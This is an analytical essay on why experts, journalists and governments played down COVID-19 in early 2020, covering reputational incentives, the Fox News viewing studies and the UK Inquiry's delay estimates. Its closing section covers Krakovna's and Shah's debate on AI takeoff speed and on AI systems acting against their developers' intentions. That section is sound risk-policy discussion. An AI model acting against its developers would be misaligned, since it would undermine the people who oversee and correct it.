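People who had played down the virus often defended themselves by pointing out that many others had done the same, which fits the model. In slides, Moreno de Barreda calls this mechanism "share the blame". BuzzFeed and Mother Jones both said their articles had reflected the information or official guidance of the time. UnHerd reports that when the Sunday Times criticised the British government's slow start, the government replied that the editor of The Lancet had himself warned on 24 January of media overreaction. The editor accused the government of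 "rewriting history".

The microbiologist Berezow also defended himself by citing others, in *Truth*, a 2020 article for the American Council on Science and Health. A website had accused him of downplaying the threat because he had called influenza the bigger danger. He replied that the Washington Post and the Daily Beast had said so too, and quoted Anthony Fauci telling Americans on 21 January that the virus was "not a major threat". These defences show that it helps, after a mistake, to be able to point to others who made it, but not that anyone had planned on this in January. They also show that sharing a mistake doesn't fully protect those who made it, because each of these people and outlets had to answer for it.

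Better evidence comes from stock analysts, who publish forecasts that researchers can check against results. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over forecasts that departed from the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus tended to make better career moves than equally accurate colleagues. When analysts covered shares that their own firm had helped to sell, optimism mattered more to their careers and accuracy mattered less. The motive to favor those shares is specific to finance, and a health reporter has no comparable product to protect.

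A later test, *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, compares analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability. The results suggest that people with a high reputation are less likely to follow the herd, because they have more confidence in their own information and more protection if things go badly. Some early warners in 2020 fit this pattern. Alexander repeats a list of people who were right about the virus, including Bill Gates and several well-known technology investors, none of whom needed approval from an editor or a university. But William Schaffner and Paul Offit also had excellent reputations, and they dismissed the virus anyway. They apparently did so in good faith, and reputational herding can only explain why people keep quiet about a worry they already have.

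### Two thresholds for a warning

A probability that is high enough to justify preparing may be much too low to make a warning worthwhile for the person who gives it. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100, which a society could avoid by preparing, and preparation costs 2 whether or not the disaster comes. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, the society should prepare when:

*p* × 100 > 2

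This is true whenever the probability is above 2 per cent.

Now take a commentator who loses 4 in reputation if she warns and nothing happens, but only 1 if she reassures people along with everyone else and the disaster comes. She loses nothing if she turns out to be right. Warning is better for her only when:

(1 − *p*) × 4 < *p* × 1

This requires a probability above 80 per cent. The next table gives the expected loss from each choice. The society's losses are on a different scale from the commentator's, so only the two choices within each pair can be compared.

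| Chance of disaster | Society prepares | Society does nothing | Commentator warns | Commentator reassures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1 | 3.96 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 50 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2 | 90 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

When the chance of disaster is between 2 and 80 per cent, the society should prepare but the commentator is better off keeping quiet. If ten outbreaks each have a 10 per cent chance of becoming a disaster, a commentator who warns every time will on average raise nine false alarms and lose 36, while one who always reassures will lose 1. A society that prepares every time will spend 20, while one that never does will lose 100 on average. Even the superforecasters' 3 per cent would have justified preparing, if it had been their estimate for a disaster on this scale.

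The numbers are invented, and the gap between the commentator's threshold and society's depends on them. The example also leaves out any reward for a correct warning. If being right early earned her 5, her threshold would fall from 80 to 40 per cent. She would need a reward of 195 for it to fall to society's 2 per cent. Tufekci and Kelsey Piper won praise later, but nobody could count on that in February.

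Other people may lose very little by raising a false alarm. Kuran and Sunstein thought news outlets gained readers by stressing danger, so a tabloid might have a threshold well below society's. Bloggers have no employer to embarrass, and the UnHerd writer recalled some of them recommending stockpiling and masks weeks before journalists did, though he admitted he might be remembering only the ones who were right. The two thresholds therefore help explain the caution of specialists and health reporters better than that of the press as a whole.

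A commentator can also avoid both kinds of loss by saying something that can't turn out to be wrong. UnHerd calls this "vague verbiage", a term it borrows from Philip Tetlock, the political scientist whose research identified the superforecasters. No number of deaths would disprove "don't panic yet" or "be alert, not afraid". Writers risk even less by using such phrases than by joining a shared forecast, but the phrases still reassure readers.

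### A failure of decision or of prediction

Alexander blamed bad decisions more than bad forecasts, because even good forecasters are often surprised. Shortly before the 2016 election, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29 per cent chance of winning, and superforecasters gave Britain a 23 per cent chance of voting to leave the European Union. Alexander didn't think either forecast was a mistake, since events with those odds happen fairly often. He had been unable to predict the pandemic himself. He gave himself a B-minus for starting to prepare half-heartedly in mid-February and advising his readers to prepare in early March.

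Alexander contrasts two imaginary people, Goofus and Gallant. When Goofus hears that a pandemic might be coming, he carries on as normal until there is proof. Gallant asks experts how likely it is. If they say 10 or 20 per cent, he weighs the downsides of early measures against the harm they might prevent, and concludes that the measures are worthwhile. Alexander argues that the right course of action was clear despite uncertainty about the virus. He says a good article in February would have told readers that nobody knew how things would develop, "so you should definitely stop large gatherings".

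He doesn't want journalists to overrule doctors. He is a psychiatrist, and he thought the results were terrible when he read a journalist who tried this in his field. Instead, he would ask any reporter who relied on experts how confident those experts were, as a percentage. That question could also have made warning less risky. Piper did not want to get ahead of public health officials, but a reporter who prints an official's own estimate of 10 per cent is only reporting what the official thinks.

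The UnHerd writer found this argument persuasive and applied it to his own work. He noted that nobody plays Russian roulette, even though the odds of surviving are 83 per cent. The superforecaster Tom Liptay told him that a government should prepare for an outcome so bad that there is only a 5 per cent chance of anything worse, rather than for the outcome in the middle of the range.

Tufekci's essay came out before Alexander's, but it contains a reply to his argument. Farhad Manjoo had by then admitted being wrong about the "pandemic panic", and had called the pandemic a "black swan", an event nobody could foresee. Tufekci answered that it was "predictable and predicted", and called it a gray rhino, meaning an obvious danger that people neglect. She pointed to the danger to hospitals and to SARS, which had threatened to become a pandemic even in the less connected world of 2003. She also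 thought that the Chinese government, which cares a great deal about its own survival, would not have closed off a huge city over a minor threat. She thought the public needed to hear that a tsunami was about to land, and that it was absurd to call it no threat "for now".

Tufekci and Alexander disagree partly about what people should have predicted. Specialists had been saying for years that some respiratory virus would eventually cause a pandemic, and in that sense Tufekci is clearly right. It was much harder to say in January whether this outbreak would be the one, and the forecasts from February support Alexander. If skilled forecasters with a strong interest in being right put a low probability on rapid spread, the answer can't have been obvious. But Tufekci could reply that the forecasters made the same mistake as everyone else, by studying case counts and not asking what would happen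 to hospitals.

Alexander offers no record of the probabilities that early preparers had in mind, so he can't show that they merely reacted better to the same odds as the experts. At least one early warner, Amesh Adalja, made a different prediction because he thought containment was impossible. Alexander also treats Goofus as a poor reasoner. If the two thresholds are roughly right, many people who behaved like Goofus may have reasoned well about their own interests, and a lesson in probability would not have changed what they said. The UnHerd writer thought such incentives were the main problem.

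### The alarms people remembered

Preparing for unlikely disasters means accepting many false alarms. If a society prepares whenever the chance of disaster reaches 2 per cent, 49 of every 50 preparations made at that threshold will be for something that never happens. In early 2020, Americans and Europeans could remember several false alarms.

In 1976 an outbreak of swine flu at an army base in New Jersey led President Gerald Ford's government to begin vaccinating the whole country. The expected pandemic never came. Some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and officials stopped the programme. American health officials came to see the episode as the standard example of an alarm that had itself done harm.

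A different swine flu did cause a pandemic in 2009, but it was milder than many had feared. Britain spent an estimated £1 billion on drugs and vaccines, or about £16 per person. *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting* (Mandeville, O'Neill and colleagues, 2013) describes how the government made its decisions. On 11 May, two weeks after the first British cases, it decided to buy vaccine for 45 per cent of the population. A month later, WHO declared a pandemic and said it expected moderate severity. By the end of June the government had contracts for 132 million doses, enough to vaccinate everyone twice.

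Official statements in those weeks were mostly calm, and the stronger warnings came from academics. Mandeville and colleagues examined 425 articles in British national newspapers and found 74 instances of an academic assessing the risk. The academic rated the risk higher than an official body did in 44 of these and lower in only 13. Eighteen of the 61 academics had financial links to drug companies, such as consultancies, shares or research grants. Academics with these links rated the risk higher than officials did in 35 of their 45 assessments, compared with 9 of 29 for the others. Only three of the articles mentioned a possible conflict of interest.

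The companies' money gave people who remembered 2009 a reason to wonder whether the next professor to raise an alarm stood to gain from it. The money may not have influenced anyone, since firms may prefer to hire specialists who already take influenza seriously.

German newspapers became much more critical once the danger had passed. Husemann and Fischer (2015), in *Content analysis of press coverage during the H1N1 influenza pandemic in Germany*, found criticism of political decisions or official communication in 9 of 124 articles from June and July 2009, and in 11 of 16 from August 2010. By then the German states had agreed to order 50 million doses of vaccine, and the confirmed death toll was about 250. The 2010 sample is very small, and the study did not count complaints about overreaction separately from other complaints. Still, officials who remembered that coverage had some reason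 to expect criticism if they prepared for another disease that turned out to be mild.

Neither purchase was necessarily a mistake. Governments had to order vaccine before they knew how severe the pandemic would be, and £16 a head is a modest price for protection against a bad one. Critics who judge such a decision only by its result will usually call it a waste, even when it was a sensible precaution.

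An early warning that works can look the same afterwards as one that was never needed. In 2014 the CDC projected a million Ebola cases if nobody took further steps to control the epidemic, but doctors, governments and aid agencies did take such steps. Tufekci had repeated the projection in an article that year and told readers to "let that sink in". Alexander doesn't count this against her, partly because warnings like hers may have helped to contain the epidemic. He also notes that she had only said Ebola might become a catastrophe and that people should prepare, which is what she said about the coronavirus six years later.

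Berezow drew the opposite lesson from this history, writing that "Chicken Littles have a very bad track record" and that betting against them is usually safe. He quoted David Harsanyi of National Review, who could recall warnings about perhaps a dozen epidemics, none of which had become seriously frightening for Americans. Berezow added that the new virus was about 85 per cent genetically similar to the SARS virus, and that it was therefore reasonable to expect it to infect several thousand people and then disappear.

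A dozen false alarms are weaker evidence than this suggests. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace, if something has failed to happen in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). For twelve outbreaks this gives 1/14, or about 7 per cent. The rule assumes that the outbreaks are alike and that nothing else is known about them, so the figure is only a rough guide. But it is more than three times the threshold for preparing in the earlier example. Someone who dismisses every warning will usually be right, but can still lose far more than he gains.

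### Places where an alarm had been real

KFF Health News attributes the quick responses of Taiwan and South Korea to their experience of SARS. That fits Taiwan, but MERS hit South Korea harder, in 2015. In both places, an official who acted early against a new coronavirus could point to a disaster that the public had lived through.

Hong Kong, which SARS had hit hard in 2003, shows that the memory of an epidemic can matter even without much help from the government. Tufekci describes its government as largely unresponsive in early 2020. Residents began keeping their distance in January, wore masks almost universally, and demanded closures while officials delayed. In late March, during a second wave, the city had about 360 known cases in total.

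People who remember a real outbreak are more forgiving of false alarms and less forgiving of missed threats. In Hong Kong, nobody looked eccentric for wearing a mask in January, and an official who ignored a new coronavirus could expect the public to be furious. In the United States the incentives were reversed, because most of the alarms people remembered had come to nothing.

We can't tell from a few places how much of the difference was due to memory of SARS. Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong also had closer links with China, which gave them more obvious reasons to act early, and masks were already common there. Canada doesn't fit the theory well. Toronto had a deadly SARS outbreak in 2003, yet Canadian officials were still describing the risk to the public as low in February 2020.

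### Does crying wolf destroy trust?

Wilson and Fauci had a better reason for caution than protecting their own reputations. If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, each one harms the public as well as the person who raised it. The earlier calculation left this out. Suppose that every false alarm does damage of *L* by weakening the response to future disasters. Preparing is then worthwhile when:

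*p* × 100 > 2 + (1 − *p*) × *L*

If *L* is 10, so that one false alarm does a tenth as much harm as a disaster, the threshold rises from 2 per cent to about 11 per cent, which would justify silence about many small risks. But for the society's threshold to reach the commentator's 80 per cent, *L* would have to be 390, so that each false alarm did nearly as much harm as four disasters. Concern for public trust can therefore justify some caution, but much less than a commentator's self-interest would recommend.

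Tornado warnings are a good test of how large this effect is, because American forecasters issue many of them and most turn out to be false alarms. Researchers have found more deaths and injuries in parts of the country where false alarms are more common, as Wilson's remark would suggest, but surveys disagree about whether residents there are less likely to take shelter. In laboratory experiments with weather forecasts, false alarms only moderately reduced people's trust and their willingness to follow advice, and people made better decisions when the forecast included a probability.

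These findings may not apply directly to epidemics. Responding to a tornado warning means going to a safe room for about an hour or less, and the same household may hear several warnings in a year. Pandemic alarms come a few times in a decade, and responding to one can mean giving up work or school for months. People have time to forget a false alarm before the next one, but they might find it harder to forgive because they gave up more.

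The evidence that past alarms about epidemics reduced trust is mostly testimony like Gostin's. He and Adalja were talking about experts and officials as much as the public, which makes the effect more worrying, since it is the job of experts and officials to assess each new outbreak afresh. Wilson also considers only false alarms. People can lose trust in officials who told them not to worry, too, as Aaronson and others did after the advice on masks changed.

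A warning that includes a probability should hurt the speaker's reputation less when nothing happens, because they have already said that nothing might happen. But one outcome can't show whether a 10 per cent estimate was good, so readers need a longer record. The UnHerd writer started one at the end of his article, on the advice of Liptay and another superforecaster. He gave a 65 per cent chance that Britain would have fewer than 50,000 confirmed COVID-19 deaths by 1 April 2021, but it had more than 120,000 by then.

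## What dismissal changed in behaviour, policy and deaths

The dismissive coverage of early 2020 caused deaths only if it made people slower to protect themselves or governments slower to act, and the delay let the virus kill more people. The evidence that coverage affected behaviour is fairly good, but nearly all of it comes from American cable television. Delay leads to more deaths while an epidemic is growing, though researchers disagree about how many it caused in 2020. The evidence that coverage affected government policy is the weakest, because governments had several other reasons to be slow and it is hard to isolate the effect of the press.

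### Two hosts on one channel

People choose their news, so a programme's viewers may be calm for reasons other than the programme. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) reduced this problem by comparing *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, which ran back to back on Fox News. They were the most-watched cable news programmes in the United States, with about four million daily viewers each. Both were conservative and broadly supported President Trump. The researchers used software to compare transcripts from 2019 and found that few other evening programmes were as similar to *Hannity* as Carlson's was.

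The two hosts then treated the virus very differently. Carlson spent much of his 28 January programme on it and returned to it throughout February. Hannity mentioned it in late January and not again until the end of February, when he played down the threat and accused Democrats of exploiting it. The researchers paid online workers to read the scripts and judge whether each indicated that the virus would kill or seriously sicken many Americans. Carlson's programme scored highest and Hannity's lowest for almost the whole period, until the two converged in mid-March.

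On 3 April, the researchers asked 1,045 Republican Fox viewers aged 55 or over when they had first changed their habits because of the virus, for example by washing their hands more often or cancelling a trip. Hannity's viewers had changed their habits four to five days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's three to four days earlier, after adjusting for demographics and other viewing. Carlson's viewers were also about 12 percentage points more likely than other Fox viewers to have changed their habits before 1 March, and Hannity's about 11 points less likely.

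These answers depended on memory, and people who didn't want to worry may have preferred Hannity in the first place. So the researchers also compared deaths across American counties, looking at how much larger Hannity's local audience was than Carlson's. An increase of one standard deviation in that difference, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, was associated with 4 per cent more deaths by 28 March and 9 per cent more by 11 April.

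Even then, places that prefer Hannity might differ in some other way that helps the virus spread. The researchers therefore looked for an "instrument", something that shifts people towards one programme for reasons unrelated to the virus, and chose local habits about when to watch television. For example, Fox News might be equally popular in two towns, but people who watch other channels usually have the television on during Hannity's hour in the first town and an hour earlier in the second. If Fox viewers keep similar hours to their neighbours, more of them will see Hannity in the first town, whatever they think about epidemics. Viewing habits should affect Hannity's audience most where Fox is popular, so the researchers multiplied the share of non-Fox households watching television during his hour by Fox's local audience share at other times.

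With this method, the same difference in viewing was associated with 26 per cent more deaths by 28 March and 38 per cent more by 4 April. The estimate for 11 April was 33 per cent, but it was no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The method is valid only if the combination of viewing hours and Fox's popularity affects deaths only through these two programmes. Bursztyn and colleagues found no significant relationship between this combination and local age, education or voting, but they could not rule out a substantial one with income or race.

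The timing also suggests a causal effect. The two programmes differed most in mid-February, and their viewers' behaviour differed most about two weeks later. The difference in cases followed two weeks after that, and the difference in deaths another two weeks later. A lasting difference between the counties would not explain this sequence.

The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. For 28 March, the instrumental-variable estimate is more than six times the simple comparison's. The researchers suggest that errors in the viewing figures may have weakened the simple comparison, and that the instrument gives more weight to counties with older residents. Many counties had also recorded few or no deaths by late March, so a handful of deaths could produce a large percentage difference. The effect could still be larger than the audience's share of the population would suggest, because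 viewers who took fewer precautions could infect people who had never watched either programme.

The paper's main result did not change over three years of revisions. The first version appeared on 19 April 2020, sixteen days after the survey. The June version, *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2020), estimated the effect at 32 per cent more cases on 14 March and 23 per cent more deaths on 28 March. It predicted viewing hours partly from local sunset times, since sunset tends to affect when people turn on the television. The 2022 version used the viewing hours of non-Fox households directly, and the estimate for deaths rose to 26 per cent. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 2023.

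By then they had dropped "misinformation" from the title and added an experiment on how people use opinion programmes. In December 2020 they offered about 1,000 viewers of Fox News and MSNBC, a rival channel with a left-leaning audience, a reward for correctly guessing a statistic such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases. Before guessing, each person could watch a clip from one of two news programmes or two opinion programmes. About 75 per cent of the Fox viewers and 60 per cent of the MSNBC viewers chose an opinion programme, and raising the reward from $10 to $100 made no difference. Many viewers evidently went to opinion hosts for facts, although Fox had successfully argued in court that viewers would not take one of its opinion hosts to be stating facts.

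### From cable television to newspapers

*The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (Simonov, Sacher and colleagues, 2020) studied the whole channel. Cable channels with lower numbers get more viewers, and cable companies assign the numbers in a way that has little to do with local residents, so the study used channel numbers to estimate the effect of watching Fox. It measured how many people stayed at home from mobile phone location data. A 10 per cent increase in Fox viewing reduced the share of people staying at home by 1.3 percentage points in the 2020 version, and by 0.76 points in the version published in 2022, which used data from about eight million phones. The results for CNN and MSNBC were inconclusive.

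This is better evidence about resistance to restrictions than about the calm of January and February. Simonov and colleagues found an effect only from early March. It was largest in late March and April, when the White House was recommending distancing and several Fox hosts were still criticising it. They also could not tell whether viewers were responding to coverage of the virus or had learned over many years to distrust experts. The comparison of Hannity and Carlson is less affected by that problem, because both hosts' viewers watched the same channel.

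Mobile phone data suggest that early coverage had little effect on whether people stayed at home. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated that the difference between the two programmes reduced staying at home by at most 0.8 percentage points, and a second set of phone data gave no statistically significant result. Few Americans stayed at home before mid-March, whatever they watched. In February, the people in the survey who had changed their behaviour mostly reported washing their hands more and keeping away from others, including at large events, and early coverage could have affected these habits.

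Measures of perceived risk are weak evidence about the effect of media coverage. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a survey by Allcott and others that found substantial differences between Republicans and Democrats in how dangerous they thought the virus was, both to themselves and in general. They also cite Barrios and Hochberg, who found from internet searches that people in more Republican areas perceived less risk. But party loyalty affects both which channel people watch and which politicians they believe, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of coverage. A national poll that finds more worry in March than in January doesn't isolate it either, because the epidemic had grown as well as the coverage.

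A newspaper article that ranked the virus below flu probably had less effect on each reader than Hannity had on a regular viewer. Viewers could hear him every weekday evening, and relatively few Fox viewers used other sources of news. A newspaper reader in early February might have seen a reassuring headline one day and a warning the next, sometimes in the same paper. The study also compares Hannity with an unusually alarmed host, so it doesn't show what his viewers would have done if he had been neutral. In mid-February, when the two programmes differed most, Hannity was ignoring the virus altogether, whereas people who read the flu comparisons at least learned that it existed.

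But the flu comparisons appeared in many outlets, so even a small effect on each reader could have added up. People who rely on an opinion host for facts may well rely on a confident headline too. Reassuring articles plausibly delayed some readers' precautions by a few days, but none of this research measured the effect of newspapers.

### Why governments were slow

In the United States, coverage and policy influenced each other. On 2 February Trump told Hannity in an interview that "we pretty much shut it down coming in from China". On 9 March he accused the media and the Democrats of inflaming the situation, and quoted the Surgeon General's assurance that the risk to the average American was low. The next day Hannity compared about 30 American deaths from the virus with 26 people shot in Chicago over a weekend. Simonov and colleagues report that the host began calling the virus a "crisis"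 only after Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March.

Dismissive coverage could also have affected policy through voters, since a calm public doesn't demand action. A study by Adolph and others, cited by Bursztyn and colleagues, found that Republican governors and governors of states with more Trump supporters were slower to close schools and businesses and to issue stay-at-home orders. Those governors may have been responding to calm voters, but they may also have been following the president or acting on their own views.

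The failure of American testing is a strong rival explanation. In early February the CDC sent state laboratories test kits with a faulty component, and most could not get reliable results from them. Federal rules kept many other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. Officials therefore had no good way to detect local spread, however worried they were.

The shortage of tests also made the dismissive articles seem more plausible, because it kept the number of confirmed cases low. In February a journalist could truthfully write that the country had about a dozen confirmed cases, and an official could decide to wait based on the same count. Calm coverage and slow policy would then have occurred together even if neither had influenced the other. But officials who were more worried might have fixed the tests sooner, so complacency may have contributed to the testing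 failure too.

Chinese concealment explains the smaller part of the delay. About three weeks passed between the first notice in Wuhan and the announcement on 20 January that health workers had caught the virus. Those weeks were valuable, and foreign governments could not have acted on information they didn't have. But another 53 days passed before Trump declared a national emergency, and the main warnings were public for most of that time.

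The fullest official account of a government's delay comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry under the former judge Heather Hallett. Its report on political decision-making, published in November 2025, describes the response of the British, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments as a repeated case of "too little, too late". Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" in her statement on publication, *Module 2 Report*.

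The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* gives several reasons for this. Because Britain had little testing capacity and poor surveillance, ministers did not appreciate how far the virus was spreading undetected. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. The Department of Health and Social Care gave misleading assurances, and many people believed that the country was well prepared. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too heavily on the UK government, which often sidelined its own Cabinet and had a "toxic and chaotic culture" at its centre.

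The Inquiry's summary does not list press coverage among the causes. This is only weak evidence that coverage didn't matter, because an inquiry into government decisions may not have looked for its effects. The Inquiry does blame reassurance, but from a government department. Being told by their own officials that the country was ready could have made ministers complacent without any influence from the press.

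The comparison with flu also affected policy through official plans, where it may have done more harm than in any headline. Britain's main pandemic plan was written in 2011 for influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so the government would treat the sick and try to limit the disruption. Officials who started from this plan had less reason to consider suppressing the virus, as South Korea was doing.

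The autumn of 2020 is further evidence that governments could be slow without dismissive coverage. By then tens of thousands of people in Britain had died, and the virus was clearly a serious threat. The Inquiry found that the British, Welsh and Northern Irish governments still acted too late again. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" did not begin until 23 October. The Inquiry thought a short lockdown in England in late September or early October might have made the November lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Whatever delayed ministers that autumn, such as concern about the harm restrictions would do or disagreements among themselves, could have delayed them in March too.

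### What a week's delay cost

Researchers use simulations to estimate how many deaths an earlier response would have prevented. In these simulations, infected people pass the virus to others at a rate that changes over time. The researchers adjust that rate until the simulated cases or deaths match the recorded ones. The fitted rate usually falls sharply around the time when governments imposed restrictions. The researchers then move this fall a week earlier, run the simulation again and count how many fewer people die.

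A simple calculation shows why a week can matter so much. Suppose infections double every *d* days until the restrictions begin, and then decline at the same pace whenever that happens. If the restrictions begin seven days earlier, the whole epidemic is smaller, and the share of deaths that still occurs is:

2^(−7/*d*)

The table gives the reduction in deaths for several doubling times.

| Doubling time before restrictions | Fewer deaths if restrictions begin a week earlier |
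|---|---|
| 3.8 days | 72% |
| 5 days | 62% |
| 7 days | 50% |
| 14 days | 29% |

The first row uses the doubling time implied by Nate Silver's estimate for American hospitalisations in late March. At that speed, a country that acted a week earlier would have avoided almost three quarters of its first-wave deaths.

Pei, Kandula and Shaman, researchers at Columbia University, modelled how COVID-19 spread within and between US counties in 2020. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the Columbia researchers found that introducing measures such as distancing and stay-at-home orders one week earlier could have prevented about half of US COVID-19 deaths between 15 March and 3 May.

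The Inquiry's estimate for England is similar. On 16 March the British government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact and told households with symptoms to isolate, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that there would then have been about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* traces the figure to modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London and gives the reduction as 48 per cent, which implies about 48,000 deaths in the first wave.

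By the formula above, a 48 per cent reduction corresponds to a doubling time of about 7.4 days. That is slow for an epidemic in which nobody takes precautions, so the estimate appears to allow for some change in behaviour before the lockdown. It compares an order on 16 March with the advice the government actually gave that day, which is a narrower comparison than some headlines suggested. It doesn't cover what a government that had prepared throughout February could have achieved. The Inquiry thought that earlier advice and isolation, when there were fewer cases, might have shortened the lockdown or avoided it completely.

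### The critics' case

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two academics at Oxford, objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact. Their criticism of the wording is fair. The Inquiry's summary says there "would have been" about 23,000 fewer deaths, but that number depends on the modellers' assumptions about what would happen after an earlier order. Giving a range and stating the assumptions with it would have been more accurate.

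An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) went further and called the estimate "simply not credible". It cited a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. But an average over many places and dates is a poor guide to how much one week mattered in England in March, because a lockdown may save many lives during rapid growth and very few after infections have peaked. The meta-analysis is a good reason to doubt that lockdowns always worked well, but a weaker reason to reject an estimate about timing.

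The most serious objection is that people were already changing their behaviour. A model that attributes the whole fall in transmission to a lockdown order will overstate the order's effect, because people would have taken some precautions anyway. In the extreme case, infections would have peaked in the same week without a lockdown, and moving the order would have changed little. Some evidence from London counts against that extreme. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* quotes a letter from the weekend before the lockdown, which complained of busy shopping areas and crowded public transport and said that people were ignoring the government's advice or found it unclear. But one letter can't show how much contact had fallen overall, and busy streets can still be much emptier than usual.

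This objection makes early reassurance more important. If lockdowns achieved little because most of the benefit came from voluntary precautions, then deaths depended heavily on how soon ordinary people became worried. The media could affect that directly, without any change in government policy, so anyone who accepts the objection should be especially concerned about articles that told people not to take precautions.

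*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, makes a broader case against the restrictions. It argues that experts had doubted before 2020 whether closures would work well against a pandemic, and that governments then adopted them without properly weighing the harm they would do. It also finds no clear sign that American states with stricter restrictions had fewer COVID-19 deaths before vaccines arrived. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because states with worse outbreaks had more reason to impose strict rules. The book's argument is also mainly about how strict the restrictions were and how long they lasted. A government could have acted earlier in March and also lifted its restrictions sooner.

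Macedo and Lee also argue that people who questioned the restrictions met with hostility instead of a fair hearing. If so, the reputational pressure that had discouraged warnings in January was discouraging criticism of the restrictions a few months later. A full account of what went wrong would then include the damage from closed schools and lost work as well as the deaths from delay. Early 2020 does not show that the more alarmed side of an argument is always right.

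Even if the estimates for England and the United States are correct, they count the deaths from delay, whatever caused it. Attributing some of those deaths to dismissive coverage would require knowing how many days it added, and the evidence on policy doesn't show that. On the Inquiry's figures, acting one day earlier would have prevented about 9 per cent of the deaths in England's first wave, or roughly 4,300. Dismissive coverage would have done very serious harm if it caused a single day of the delay, but it may not have caused any.

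## How COVID-19 became an argument about AI

AI safety researchers began drawing lessons from the pandemic in its first months. In 2020 one of them, Victoria Krakovna, treated it as a test of how institutions might handle the gradual arrival of advanced AI. By 2026 writers for a general audience were making a simpler comparison. They argued that people who doubt that AI will change much, or do much harm, are repeating the mistake of those who told the public to worry about the flu instead.

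### Krakovna's test of institutions

Krakovna wrote about "slow takeoff", a scenario in which AI transforms the world over years rather than suddenly. She used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, in which the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, so even in a slow takeoff the economy would grow far faster than it ever has. Many people consider this scenario safer because institutions would have time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem. Krakovna argued that governments had the same three opportunities with COVID-19 and that most wasted them.

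On learning from experience, she wrote that health authorities had learned from earlier epidemics such as SARS, but that some of the lessons did not apply to a virus that people could spread without having symptoms. She thought something similar could happen with AI if methods developed to control weaker systems failed on more general ones. She was right about SARS, which had led many scientists to doubt the first reports that people without symptoms were spreading COVID-19.

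Krakovna noted that Western countries had at least a month's warning, while the epidemic was spreading in China, in which to buy protective equipment and expand testing. Experts had also been warning about such an outbreak for years. Most governments still failed to take cheap precautions against a danger that everyone recognised in principle. She considered this a bad sign for AI, because its risks are less tangible and less well understood.

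Krakovna's third heading was consensus. Some people were still dismissing the virus in March 2020, so anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before most people agreed, and risk looking hysterical. She saw the same thing in discussions of AI, where dismissing the risk seems prudent and calling for early action seems panicky. She also thought people might keep deciding that each new advance was not real AI, and so might not agree about the danger until it was too late to act.

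Krakovna concluded that slow takeoff might not be much safer than fast takeoff unless institutions improved. Her argument was about how well governments would respond to a danger from AI, and it assumed that there would be one. She called the argument speculative and said that the pandemic had changed her assessment of AI risk only slightly.

Krakovna added more examples after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. The British government had delayed a lockdown against the earlier Alpha variant because it did not want to cancel Christmas, although it was well known by then that timing mattered. Several countries had banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading there. People were still disinfecting surfaces in many buildings long after it was clear that the virus rarely spread that way. But Krakovna thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the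 original virus. She saw this as some reason for hope, because it suggested that institutions can improve with practice, at least when the new danger resembles the last one.

The argument also came to include the possibility that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Krakovna thought that even an uncertain chance of this should have made governments look harder at gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or more dangerous in order to study it. She knew of no major new effort to ban such research. In 2026 the Washington Examiner opinion article *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* also used gain-of-function research to warn about AI.

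### The replies to Krakovna

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Krakovna's argument for a newsletter, thought the pandemic had given governments problems they had not faced before. In earlier epidemics, a country short of masks could buy them from one the disease had not reached, but in 2020 there was no such country. He expected AI to pose fewer new problems, because the underlying reasons an AI system might act against its developers' intentions would already be visible in weaker systems and would not change much as the systems became more powerful.

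A commenter called Raemon found this very surprising, because advanced AI would be completely unprecedented and pandemics are not. Raemon also listed failures in 2020 that involved no new problem, such as the American regulator obstructing testing and officials waiting three weeks to order lockdowns. Krakovna added that anyone planning for a respiratory pandemic could have foreseen a shortage of protective equipment. Shah accepted that governments had failed even at familiar tasks and amended his comment to say that this objection did not explain away their failure.

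Shah kept his other two objections. Most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for the virus, but he thought a slow takeoff would allow several years for the important decisions. He admitted that AI might never produce a single crisis that forced anyone to decide quickly. He argued that developers can choose not to release a dangerous AI system, whereas nobody can stop new diseases from appearing. Krakovna replied that people can make pandemics less likely by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. Shah agreed but did not think such measures could eliminate pandemics.

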